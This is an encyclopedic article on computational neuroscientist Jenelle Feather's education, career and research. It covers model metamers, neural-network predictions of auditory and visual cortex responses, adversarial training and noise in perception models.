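# Jenelle Feather: career and research on human and machine perception

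## Education and career, from MIT to Carnegie Mellon

Jenelle Feather is a computational neuroscientist who studies hearing and vision. She builds artificial neural networks that recognise sounds and images, and compares them with human listeners and viewers and with recordings of brain activity. Her best-known method uses model metamers, which are synthetic sounds and images that produce nearly the same response in a network as natural ones do, but that people often cannot recognise. In 2025 she joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as an assistant professor, with a joint post in psychology and the Neuroscience Institute. She leads the Laboratory for Computational Perception, according to her profile on The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

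The Neuroscience Institute's directory, Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty*, lists Feather among the core faculty, who advise students and vote on the institute's business. The Simons Foundation's *Jenelle Feather, Ph.D* still describes her as a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute in New York, the post she held before Carnegie Mellon. Her departmental profile, Carnegie Mellon University's *Jenelle Feather*, gives her fields as perception, computational cognitive neuroscience and NeuroAI, a recent name for research that combines neuroscience, cognitive science and artificial intelligence.

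### Physics, perception and brain imaging

Feather earned two bachelor's degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2013, in physics and in brain and cognitive sciences. In her final year she won MIT's Hans-Lukas Teuber Award for academic work in brain and cognitive sciences, after honourable mentions in 2011 and 2012. The Krell Institute's *Jenelle Feather* gives the fullest chronology of her early career; the institute runs a graduate fellowship that she later held.

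In a 2026 interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Feather traced her interest in hearing to taking a class on perception at about the same time as a physics course on vibrations and waves. The physics course taught her the Fourier transform, which calculates how much of each pure frequency a complicated wave contains. In the perception class, she learned that the inner ear does something very similar. Sound reaches the cochlea as a pressure wave and sends a travelling wave along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue whose physical properties change along its length. Each frequency therefore moves a different part of the membrane most, and the nerve fibres there respond to that frequency. As she put it, "a floppy piece of biological material performs an elegant mathematical transformation". The hearing models in her research begin with a simulation of what the cochlea does, though she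 does not study its mechanics now.

Feather called her path to her present research "very roundabout", and her early publications range widely. She was a research assistant to Nancy Kanwisher, an MIT neuroscientist known for work on brain regions that respond selectively to one kind of thing, such as faces. She co-authored the group's 2016 paper on the development of reading, which found that the brain area for written words has its characteristic connections before it takes on that function. She also contributed to the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 paper in *Science*, for which many psychologists repeated published experiments to see how many of the results held up. In another project with Kanwisher, the team recorded from electrodes inside people's skulls and found a population of neurons in auditory cortex that responds selectively to song.

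In 2015 Feather received the Ralph Kellogg Chancellor's Endowed Fellowship from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and declined a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. Receiving the UCSF award does not mean she enrolled there, and all her degrees are from MIT. In 2016 she published two conference papers with Jack Gallant, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues. The papers were about people's brain responses to natural stories, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity.

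The goal in those papers is to predict the response of each voxel, a small cube of the brain in a scan, as a weighted sum of features of the story. With many features and noisy data, an ordinary regression fits the noise as well as the signal. Tikhonov regression, the subject of the papers, adds a penalty on the weights, so that a weight grows large only if the data support it enough. The simplest version, ridge regression, applies the same penalty to every weight. Feather used ridge regression again in 2023 to test how well artificial networks predict activity in the visual cortex.

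### What a neural network is, and why neuroscientists use one

By 2016 Feather was a doctoral student at MIT under Josh McDermott, in the Laboratory for Computational Audition. Most of her research since then has been on artificial neural networks.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero. The units are arranged in stages, such as layers or blocks of layers, and each stage works on the output of the one before. A stage's activations are the numbers its units produce in response to an input. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training, usually by going through many examples with known answers and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce the errors.

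Feather described one such network, for speech, in a talk at her fellowship's annual meeting, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, 2020). Its task was to identify which of 793 words was spoken in the middle of a two-second clip with background noise. Its input was a cochleagram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, modelled on the ear's analysis of sound. The final stage gave every word a score, and the highest-scoring word was the network's answer.

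Suppose that a man with a deep voice and a small child both say "water". Their cochleagrams look quite different because the voices differ in pitch, speed and resonance. The activations at the network's first stages differ too. The network must still output "water" both times, so the differences between the speakers must drop out at some stage. The network's representation of a sound at a given stage is the pattern of activations the sound produces there. If both recordings produce the same pattern at some late stage, even though they differ physically, the representation there is invariant to the speaker.

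Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that when two inputs produce identical activations at one stage of a purely feedforward network, no later stage can recover the difference, because later stages have no other input. Invariance can therefore grow or stay the same from one stage to the next, but it cannot shrink.

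Which differences a network discards depends on what it has learned to do. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) measured this stage by stage. They recorded the network's activations in response to 50 words, each spoken by 50 people. If each unit is treated as an axis in a space, each recording is a point, and the 50 recordings of one word form a cloud. When flat boundaries can separate the clouds easily, the word is easy to read out from the activations. The team measured this separability as capacity, the number of clouds per dimension of the space at which a flat boundary can split about half of all random two-way groupings of the clouds.

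In a network trained to recognise words, capacity for words rose towards the later stages as the clouds became smaller and spread over fewer dimensions, while information about the speaker faded. When the team trained the same architecture to recognise speakers instead, capacity for words did not rise, which is good evidence that the invariance came from the task rather than the architecture. Deep Speech 2, a different system that learns to transcribe speech letter by letter without labels for whole words, showed much the same pattern as the word network.

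A human listener also has to recognise "water" in any voice, which is a large part of why neuroscientists took an interest in these networks. Feather and colleagues explain that the networks, like biological senses, work in a hierarchy, with each level of processing feeding the next, and that they became the best machines for recognising objects and speech. It was therefore natural to suppose that the networks would learn invariances similar to the brain's: to a speaker's voice and intonation in hearing, and to an object's pose and the direction of the light in vision.

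Neural networks also have a practical advantage in being what Feather calls "stimulus-computable". Given a recording or a photograph, a network produces numbers at every stage that a researcher can compare with brain responses or people's answers to the same material. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) describe deep networks as the leading predictive models of the visual system, and hearing as less explored. That left an opening for a laboratory that specialised in sound.

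In her doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models of Sensory Systems*, Feather points to known discrepancies between neural networks and the brain in their components, how they learn and the representations that result. A network and a person may also give the same answer to every test recording but discard different information in the process. Much of Feather's doctoral research was about how to detect such differences.

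### The doctorate, Livermore and Google

From 2016 to 2020, Feather held a US Department of Energy Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, which supports doctoral students whose research depends on computing. She was also a graduate fellow of MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research and an affiliate of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

The Department of Energy's programme sends its fellows to work temporarily at a national laboratory, and in 2018 Feather went to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The Krell Institute lists her project there as "Robust anomaly detection with GANs", under Jayaraman Thiagarajan. Anomaly detection means identifying inputs that differ from the data a system has learned from. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks that train against each other. One produces artificial examples, the other learns to distinguish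 them from real ones, and each improves as the other does. The subject was outside neuroscience but would have been somewhat familiar to Feather, who makes synthetic sounds to test what a network has learned.

Her presentations at the fellowship's annual meetings partly show how her thesis developed. In 2017 she presented a poster on "sonification", which means making a model of hearing audible by synthesising sounds whose statistics match those in the model. By 2020 her subject was metamers of neural networks, and she had begun working with Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Mądry, computer scientists at MIT, on bringing networks closer to human perception. She also interned at Google before she moved to New York.

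Feather received her PhD in brain and cognitive sciences in 2022, according to both the Krell Institute and the Simons Foundation. MIT's library dates the thesis to February 2023, probably because it was formally issued some time after she finished the doctorate. Besides the study of model metamers, the thesis includes work on how well networks predict brain responses to sound, on models of sound texture, and on networks with randomness built into their responses.

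### The Flatiron Institute and the New York University connection

The Flatiron Institute is a research division of the Simons Foundation, a private foundation in New York that funds it. Its scientists use computational methods, from the analysis of large datasets to simulation. The Simons Foundation's *Eero Simoncelli Leads New Center for Computational Neuroscience* (2021) announced a neuroscience centre of about 50 staff, which would join the institute's existing centres for astrophysics, biology, mathematics and quantum physics. Simoncelli, its director, wanted it to work at a level between single neurons and behaviour, because the details of a single neuron explain little about behaviour, and behaviour alone is consistent with too many theories of the brain.

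Feather joined this centre as a Flatiron Research Fellow, a postdoctoral position. The centre offered each fellow a mentor, a research budget and the freedom to run their own research programme, according to a call for applicants, INCF's *Flatiron Research Fellow, Center for Computational Neuroscience* (2021). Appointments lasted two years, usually followed by a third, which fits the gap between Feather's doctorate and her move to Pittsburgh.

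She worked with SueYeon Chung and with Simoncelli, who had both worked on related subjects. Chung, who studies the geometry of neural activity, had collaborated with McDermott while a fellow at MIT and had co-authored the speech-recognition study with Stephenson. Simoncelli had written with McDermott on the statistics of sound textures. He had also helped to make metamers for human vision, which were images severely scrambled away from the centre of gaze that viewers could not tell from intact photographs. In her papers with Chung and Simoncelli at Flatiron, Feather turned to ways of comparing networks with brains and with one another.

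Both supervisors also held posts at New York University (NYU). Simoncelli joined in 1996 and stayed on the faculty when he became director at Flatiron in 2020, as he says in NYU's *Eero P. Simoncelli*. Chung was an assistant professor in NYU's Center for Neural Science from 2022 to 2025, according to the Simons Foundation's *SueYeon Chung, Ph.D*.

Feather's own tie to NYU is weaker. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) lists her under both the Flatiron centre and NYU's Center for Neural Science. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) lists her under Flatiron alone and Simoncelli under both institutions. An affiliation on a paper may reflect only a desk or a shared research group, and the profiles by the Simons Foundation and The Transmitter mention no NYU appointment.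 It is safest to describe her as a Flatiron fellow whose supervisors were also NYU professors.

In 2025 Feather left for Carnegie Mellon. She told an interviewer from the university that she was most attracted by its openness to collaboration across disciplines. Chung's NYU post also ended in 2025, and Chung is now at Harvard, with a part-time appointment at Flatiron.

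## Model metamers: testing whether networks and people treat the same things as alike

Model metamers take their name from the study of colour vision, where metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. Most people have three types of cone, the cells in the retina that make colour vision possible. The cones reduce any mixture of wavelengths to three numbers, one for each type. Two lights that produce the same three numbers look the same colour, even if one is a single wavelength and the other a blend of red, green and blue. Colour screens rely on this to show other colours by mixing red, green and blue light. Nineteenth-century scientists inferred from such matches that the eye has three types of detector, according to MIT News' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019).

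A stage of a neural network has metamers too. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a stage only adds their values. The images (3, 5) and (8, 0) both give 8, so they are metamers for that stage. A person asked which pixel is brighter would choose the right one in the first image and the left one in the second, so the stage has an invariance that the person lacks. Feather said in her 2020 talk that the main idea is that a good model of human perception will share people's invariances, and so their metamers.

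### Making a metamer

A real stage has thousands of units, and nobody can work out its metamers by hand, so Feather and colleagues search for them. They run a photograph or a recording through the network and store its activations at the chosen stage, A. Then they take white noise, which is random pixels or a hiss, and measure its activations at the same stage, A′. The mismatch between the two is

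‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector: square each number, add up the squares and take the square root. A mismatch of zero means identical activations.

Gradient descent then reduces the mismatch. At each of 24,000 steps, it calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel or sound sample would bring A′ closer to A, then adjusts all the values slightly. The maximum step size halves every 3,000 steps. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

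In the two-pixel example, let the original be (3, 5) and the noise (2, 1). The noise adds up to 3 instead of 8, a mismatch of 5/8. Raising either pixel reduces the mismatch equally, so the procedure raises both by the same amount and ends at (4.5, 3.5). The sum is now right, but the left pixel is still brighter, as it was in the noise, because the stage measures only the sum. In a real network, the starting noise can survive in the same way wherever a stage is insensitive to the input.

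The computer scientists Mahendran and Vedaldi had already used this kind of search in 2015 to reconstruct images from a network's activations, with an added preference for smooth images. Feather's team left out any such preference because it would come from the researchers, not the network, and could hide how strange the network's invariances were. When they added one, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than natural images.

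Gradient descent never matches the activations exactly, so each metamer had to pass two checks. On three measures, its activations had to be more similar to the original's than the activations of any two training examples in a million random pairs were to each other. The network also had to put the metamer in the same class as the original.

The team then asked people to name what they saw or heard. Classical metamer research tests whether two stimuli look or sound identical, which would be too strict here. Listeners notice differences between voices that a word-recognition network can discard, so the network's metamers might sound different from the originals even if it recognised words exactly as people do. But they should still sound like the same word. A metamer that people cannot name would also fail the stricter test, because they could tell it from the original.

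### The 2019 and 2023 experiments

Feather first presented the method in 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with McDermott and two other members of his group, post-baccalaureate student Alex Durango and research assistant Ray Gonzalez. They tested one speech network and three vision networks. People could generally recognise metamers from the networks' early stages but not from the deepest ones.

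The 2023 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* extended this to ten standard vision networks and two speech networks. Five of the vision networks were well-known designs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other five had learned from larger datasets. They included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images.

The experiments ran online, with about 20 people in each. Viewers saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a boat or a chair. Listeners did the same task as the speech networks, typing the middle word of each clip from the same 793 choices. Each person was given only one version of each of the 400 originals, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the photograph. The team also excluded people who failed simple attention checks, such as identifying the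 icons themselves.

People recognized the natural photographs and words well. In earlier laboratory sessions they had named about 89% of the photographs and 86% of the words, and the online results were similar or better. People's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage in all twelve networks. At the latest stages of the vision networks it was close to chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. Most of these metamers looked or sounded like noise, and people did not consistently mistake them for something else, such as a bear's metamer for a dog. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the originals.

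One possible explanation was training with labels, which is not how animals learn. The team therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar responses to different views of one image, such as two crops of a photograph. Metamers from the late stages of these networks were nearly as hard to recognise as those from networks trained with labels. Even networks trained to be invariant to such changes of view therefore acquire many invariances that people lack.

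Another candidate was texture bias. Standard networks often rely more on an object's surface than on its shape, so they may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Training on images with altered textures reduces this bias, but people recognised metamers from the retrained networks no better than those from standard ones.

### Adversarial training and the work with Mądry and Leclerc

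Adversarial training did make a large difference. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. At each training step, the computer works out such a change, adds it to the training image, and adjusts the network's weights towards the correct answer.

Feather worked on this with Aleksander Mądry and Guillaume Leclerc, then a graduate student. The metamer study cites a 2018 paper by Mądry and colleagues for the training procedure. *Model metamers illuminate divergences* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference paper, had the same four authors as the 2023 study.

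It was not obvious that adversarial training would help, because adversarial examples and metamers reveal opposite failures. A network classifies an adversarial example differently from its original, even though the two look the same to a person. A metamer is the same as its original to the network, but a person may not recognise it. Correcting the first failure makes a network ignore more of the differences that people ignore, but does not necessarily make it detect more of the differences that people notice.

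People recognised the metamers of every adversarially trained vision network better than those of the standard version. Training with random changes of the same size did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from training on altered images. Most of the speech networks improved too, especially when the team applied the changes to the cochleagram rather than the raw sound wave. Metamers from late network stages were still harder to recognise than natural images and sounds in every case. With only 16 categories to choose from, people can also score above chance on badly distorted pictures.

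Adversarial training makes a network's invariances more human, but robustness alone, meaning the ability to resist adversarial changes, does not seem to account for this benefit. Across 26 vision networks, more robust networks did have more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.73, where ρ is a rank correlation between −1 and 1), but most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, which varied considerably in robustness, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample of 25 is too small to rule out a modest relation.

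A comparison of two versions of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, gives cleaner evidence. Many networks shrink the image between stages by keeping only some of the values, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. This effect, called aliasing, also makes striped shirts shimmer on television. One version of AlexNet reduced aliasing by blurring the image before shrinking it. The other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and was trained with noise in its responses. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised far more of the metamers from the version with less aliasing. The improvement was mainly at the intermediate stages, with little change at the final ones.

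It was therefore still unclear why adversarial training helped. In *Study* (2023), the McGovern Institute's news report on the paper, Feather said that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks to classify. Late-stage metamers from a standard network were generally about as unrecognisable to other networks as to people. If all networks discarded the same information, the other networks should have recognised them. Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of speech networks, how well people recognised a stage's metamers closely followed how well other networks did.

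The team concluded that much of the difference between networks and people comes from idiosyncratic invariances, which one network has and others lack. The task cannot require these, since other networks do the same task without them. Adversarial training seems to remove some of them, because it made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people. The close agreement also means that researchers can screen a new network with other networks before they recruit any people.

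If the invariances are idiosyncratic, an input that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. In the two-pixel example, a second stage might subtract the left pixel from the right. An image that matches (3, 5) on both the sum, 8, and the difference, 2, can only be (3, 5). In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this with groups of three or four networks. They adjusted each image to match one network for a few steps, then the next. Groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, gave recognisable metamers even at late stages. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, gave metamers that other networks recognised less well. This fits the idea that invariances are idiosyncratic, at least for convolutional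 networks, but the study evaluated the metamers with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, not with people.

One objection to treating these invariances as a flaw is that each person may have idiosyncratic invariances too, so an image made to match one person's brain would look like noise to everybody else. The metamers would then show something common to all recognition systems rather than a difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both substantially reduce the idiosyncratic invariances, so a system can recognise things without having so many of them.

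The reply shows that large private invariances are avoidable, but not that people avoid them, and every network in the study kept some. Testing this in people would require making metamers for an individual brain, and researchers can't access a brain's responses as fully as a network's. Even if people do have private invariances, a network with different ones would be a poor model of a particular listener.

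### Searching for human metamers

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) start from human judgments, using people's answers to search for the limits of what they treat as identical. They begin with a photograph and change its texture-like statistics, which they calculate from an early, middle or late stage of an adversarially trained network. The viewer sees the original and the changed image in random order, then one of them again, and says which was repeated. The program adjusts the size of the next change according to the answers, until it finds roughly how large a change people fail to notice.

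People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early stages than to changes based on its late ones. Kamao and colleagues take this to mean that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing. Feather found the worse match in the late stages, but the two experiments measure different things. Feather tested whether people could still name an image that might be very far from the original, while Kamao and colleagues tested whether people could see any difference between the original and an image close to it. Their method could in principle compare one person's limits with another's, but only near a given photograph and in the directions that the network supplies. It would probably miss a private invariance that led to something like noise.

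In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) study what a person retains after looking at a scene. Their system generates a new scene from a low-resolution impression of the whole and sharp detail from the places where the viewer's eyes rested. Viewers judge some of the generated scenes to be the same as the originals.

### What a pass or a failure means

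A network can pass the metamer test and still be a poor model of perception. Feather and colleagues give the example of an identity mapping, which copies its input. Its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself, which people recognise easily, but the mapping cannot recognise anything. A failure is more informative because it rules out a stage of the network as a full account of how people recognise the things tested. The brain may still use that stage's representation for something else. For instance, people use averages of sound over time when they listen to textures such as rain, even though metamers made from such averages are not recognisable as speech.

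Metamer recognition also had little relation to neural prediction scores, which measure how well a network's activations predict recorded brain responses. Three of the first five vision networks were in the top four of a widely used ranking of this type when the experiments began, and they failed the metamer test like the rest. No correlation between the two measures was significant after correction for multiple tests, in vision or in hearing. The closest to significance was 0.58 across 17 networks, in the brain's speech-selective regions, so a moderate relation is possible there. Across auditory cortex as a whole, the correlation was −0.06.

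Feather and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the brain may not discard differences as these networks do. It might keep the word and the speaker's voice as separate directions in its representation, so that a listener can attend to either. Training a network on several tasks instead of one might encourage it to do the same.

The search for metamers may find some of a stage's metamers more easily than others. This bias could make one network look worse than another, but it could not produce the overall gap between people and networks, because the unrecognisable metamers exist regardless of how the search found them.

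Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, show that results depend on the search method. They searched for images that differed as much as possible from an original at one stage of a network but still produced a similar response in a single output unit, such as the one for "cup". This requirement is looser than matching every activation at a stage, so the search moves much further from the original. They also used an image generator that favours natural-looking pictures. In a test with 25 people, images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from a standard one, as in Feather's study. But this advantage shrank when the team maximised the difference at deeper stages, which had not happened with the metamers. That network's training had limited the total size of the adversarial changes. There was no such decline with training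 that limited the change to each pixel, but only other networks, not people, judged those images.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. The vision networks that people have judged with Feather's test date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a comparable human test of the leading networks of 2026. Some related evidence suggests that greater ability does not by itself bring networks closer to people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a study in which 377 people judged features learned by six vision transformers. The features of the four newer networks, including DINOv3 and SigLIP, were generally harder to interpret than those of older supervised networks of the same size, and the networks' performance on other tasks did not explain the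 difference.

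## Comparing models with brains and with one another

A metamer test shows how people respond to stimuli that a network treats as alike. Comparing a network directly with a brain or another network is harder because their parts don't correspond. One stage of a network may have many thousands of units and a brain scan a few thousand voxels, with no unit corresponding to any particular voxel. Feather's other main papers use several methods to address this problem, and these methods can give different answers about the same networks.

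### Predicting the brain's responses to sound

The broadest comparison for hearing is the study of audio networks by Tuckute and colleagues, with Feather as second of four authors. The brain data came from two earlier fMRI experiments, in which a total of 28 people listened to the same 165 everyday sounds, each two seconds long. The team tested nine publicly available networks, built for tasks such as transcribing speech or captioning audio, and ten they trained themselves.

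To predict how strongly one voxel responds to each sound, the team runs the sounds through a network and averages each unit's activation over the two seconds, because fMRI is too slow to follow changes within a sound. They choose 83 sounds at random and use ridge regression to weight the units so that the weighted sum of their activations is close to the voxel's responses. There are usually more units than sounds, so many sets of weights would fit, and the penalty on large weights determines which set is used.

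The team keeps the weights fixed and tests them on the other 82 sounds, calculating the weighted sum for each sound and correlating these predictions with the measured responses. The square of the correlation is the fraction of the voxel's variation that the stage explains.

Scanner noise would keep even a perfect model from scoring 1, so the team compares repeated scans to estimate the reliability of the voxel's responses and of the predictions, then divides the score by both reliabilities. A raw score of 0.40 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.40 / (0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.56. The voxel's result is the median over ten random divisions of the sounds. For a network's overall score, the team uses the stage that best predicts each voxel, selected with separate data.

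Most of the networks explained between 60% and 75% of the variation that was not noise. The team compared them with an older hand-built model, a bank of filters designed to imitate the tuning of neurons in auditory cortex. All ten of the team's own networks and about half of the public ones did better than this model. When the team shuffled the weights within each stage, every network did worse than the hand-built model, so the advantage came from what the networks had learned, not from their architecture.

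Models that performed well at an engineering task did not always predict brain responses well. Three public speech recognisers, including Deep Speech 2, made worse predictions than all of the team's main networks. They were trained on clean speech, while the team's speech networks were trained on speech in background noise. To test whether this mattered, the team retrained their own word and speaker networks without the noise, and the predictions became significantly worse in every comparison.

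The training task also affected how well the networks predicted brain responses. Some of the networks learned from identical recordings and differed only in the labels. Of these, networks trained to recognise words or speakers were generally best at predicting speech-selective responses, while those trained to label general sound events were best for pitch and music. A network trained on all three tasks did about as well as the best single-task network on each kind of response, and had the highest score overall. This gives some support to the idea raised in the metamer study that training on several tasks makes networks more like the brain, though only by this measure.

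Stages also corresponded to brain regions. Middle stages best predicted primary auditory cortex, where sound information first reaches the cortex, and deeper stages best predicted the areas around it. The pattern appeared in both sets of scans and in nearly all the networks that beat the hand-built model, and disappeared when the team shuffled the weights. The match is coarse, however, as the best stage for a region varied from network to network. Nor does the result show that the regions work strictly one after another.

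### Why a high score can mislead

Regression can give a few useful units most of the weight, so a network with many features that the brain lacks can still score well. Tuckute and colleagues therefore also compared representational geometry, the pattern of differences between responses to different stimuli. For every pair of sounds, they calculated how much the two responses differed in the brain and in the network. They then tested whether the pairs that differed most in one also differed most in the other. This method, called representational similarity analysis, fits no weights, so every unit contributes to the result.

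Networks that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other (R² of 0.75 and 0.79 in the two sets of scans). But on the geometric measure, all the networks scored far below the limit set by noise in the scans, and most did only modestly better than the hand-built model. The stage that best matched each region on one measure was only weakly related to the best-matching stage on the other (R² = 0.21). The geometric measure has its own weakness, because stretching one axis of a representation changes the distances between points even if the information stays the same.

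Another way to find a network's surplus features is to run the regression in both directions, predicting the network's units from the neurons as well as the neurons from the units. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) does this with recordings from 168 sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual area that responds to objects.

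A feature in a network can also predict a feature in the brain only because the two are correlated in the test sounds. Suppose all the speech recordings have more energy around one frequency than the other sounds do. A unit that measures energy at that frequency will predict the response of a speech-selective voxel, even for held-out sounds from the same collection. But a whistle at that frequency would activate the unit without strongly activating the voxel. This helps to explain how a network can have a high prediction score and still produce metamers that people can't recognise.

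The comparison also depends on how finely the brain data separate different populations of neurons. For example, in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022), including Kanwisher, used 272 electrodes in 15 patients to detect a song-selective population. Its response to music with singing was stronger than the sum of its responses to speech and instrumental music. Earlier fMRI work with the same 165 sounds had separated speech from music but had not isolated song.

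Feather's work on sound textures instead compared models by synthesising sounds from them. In *Auditory texture synthesis from task-optimized convolutional neural networks*, Feather and McDermott (2018) made textures such as bubbling water by matching only the average power in the first layer of a trained network. Listeners found these as realistic and recognisable as textures from the best earlier hand-built model, which needed several kinds of statistics from several stages. Feather later showed in her thesis that hand-built texture models could also be made much simpler and still capture what people hear.

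### What noise does to a representation

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, whereas most artificial networks give the same response every time. Joel Dapello and colleagues had earlier put a simulation of the primary visual cortex, including this randomness, at the front of a network. The network resisted adversarial changes better than a standard one, even without adversarial training. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), Dapello, Feather and Hang Le (joint first authors) and colleagues investigated whether noise and adversarial training produce this robustness in the same way.

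The team took 100 photographs and made 50 adversarial versions of each, in which no pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range. The responses to a photograph's 50 versions form a cloud of points at each stage of the network, and the team measured the cloud's width at each stage. The width stayed roughly constant in an adversarially trained network, so small changes to the image remained small in the representation. It grew in both a standard network and the network with noise, so the network with noise must have had some other defence.

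The explanation is that noise also spreads the responses to an unaltered photograph into a cloud. If the responses to adversarial versions fall inside that cloud, they resemble ordinary variation, which the later stages have learned to tolerate. The team tested this by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart at the noisy stage. The classifier did worse when the adversarial change was smaller, as expected under this explanation.

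Too much noise is harmful because the clouds for different categories also begin to overlap. In a small image network, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell as the team added noise. They found a similar balance in networks that recognised words from a noisy cochleagram, where robustness rose with the noise up to an intermediate level and then declined. At its peak, robustness was only slightly below that of an adversarially trained network.

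Training with noise also changed what the hearing networks learned. When the team switched the noise off for testing, a network trained with noise was still more robust than a standard one, and its geometry resembled that of the adversarially trained network. It was even more robust with the noise left on.

Measuring accuracy alone would have shown that both types of network were robust, but not that they were robust for different reasons. However, two networks can have clouds of equal width and still represent quite different features. The study also compared networks only with one another, so although it shows that noise like the brain's can protect a network, it doesn't show that the brain uses its noise for this purpose.

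### How equal scores can hide different errors

By 2023, many networks with different designs and training predicted activity in the visual cortex about equally well. In the first of Feather's Flatiron papers covered here, she, her joint first author Abdulkadir Canatar and their colleagues identified the components of these prediction scores. They analysed 516 stages of 32 networks, using recordings of responses to 135 texture images in visual areas V1 and V2, and to 3,200 images of objects in the later areas V4 and IT.

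When a network processes a set of images, its activations vary from image to image in certain patterns. One pattern might separate animals from vehicles, and another bright images from dark ones. Mathematically, these patterns are eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue, λᵢ, which measures how much of the network's activity follows it. The neurons' responses to the same images also follow each pattern to some extent. The alignment, Wᵢ, is the fraction of the neural activity that does so. The total prediction error is then

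E = Σ WᵢEᵢ

where Eᵢ is the error that remains for pattern i after the regression has learned from p images. Every Eᵢ starts at 1. For a given p, it is proportional to 1 / (pλᵢ + κ)², where κ is a number that depends on the regression penalty, p and all the eigenvalues together. The regression therefore learns strong patterns from a few images and weak patterns only from many. A network predicts neurons well if the patterns that are important in the neurons' activity are also strong in its own.

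The same total error can come from different sets of errors. Suppose one network has an error of 0.4 in a single pattern, and another has an error of 0.1 in each of four patterns. The team describes the difference with a radius R, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and a dimension D, which measures how many patterns share the error. The total error equals R√D. For the first network R is 0.4 and D is 1, and for the second R is 0.2 and D is 4, so both totals are 0.4.

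The formula closely matched the errors the team measured by running the regressions (R² = 0.97 for V4 and IT, and 0.90 for V1 and V2). Stages with similar total errors differed in radius and dimension, though less than the team had expected.

The team also used the formula to find out why one network makes better predictions than another. They combined the eigenvalues from one network with the alignments from another and calculated the error this hybrid would have. For area IT, the alignments from a trained network gave a low error whether the eigenvalues came from that network or from an untrained one. Training had therefore improved the predictions mainly by changing which patterns the network represented, rather than how strong they were.

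Adversarial training improved alignment with V1. In V2, V4 and IT, it made little difference to the total error but concentrated it in fewer patterns. A ranking by prediction score would place the standard and adversarially trained networks about equal in those areas, even though people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks much more often.

A ranking can also depend on the number of images. A network in which the patterns that help predict the neurons' responses are weak will score poorly in a small experiment but may outscore other networks in a larger one. The theory works best with many images, so the results for V1 and V2, which rest on fewer images, are less secure. It also assumes that neurons respond to an image in the same way every time. Because the theory explains a regression score, it reveals little about features of the network that the regression can ignore.

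Feather also worked on improving the networks. Self-supervised training may make a network too invariant to changes of view. In *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT* (2024), Yerxa, Feather and colleagues instead trained networks to preserve the differences between views in an orderly form. An earlier conference version, *Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves IT Predictivity* (2024), reports better predictions of IT responses in four datasets.

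### Finding the small changes that separate models

Prediction scores and similarity analyses usually rely on images or sounds that are very different from one another. Two networks can respond similarly to these and still respond differently to a slight change in a single image. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather and colleagues developed a way to find the slight changes to which a group of models respond most differently. Feather and David Lipshutz were joint first authors, listed alphabetically. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists the final version under the 2025 ICLR conference.

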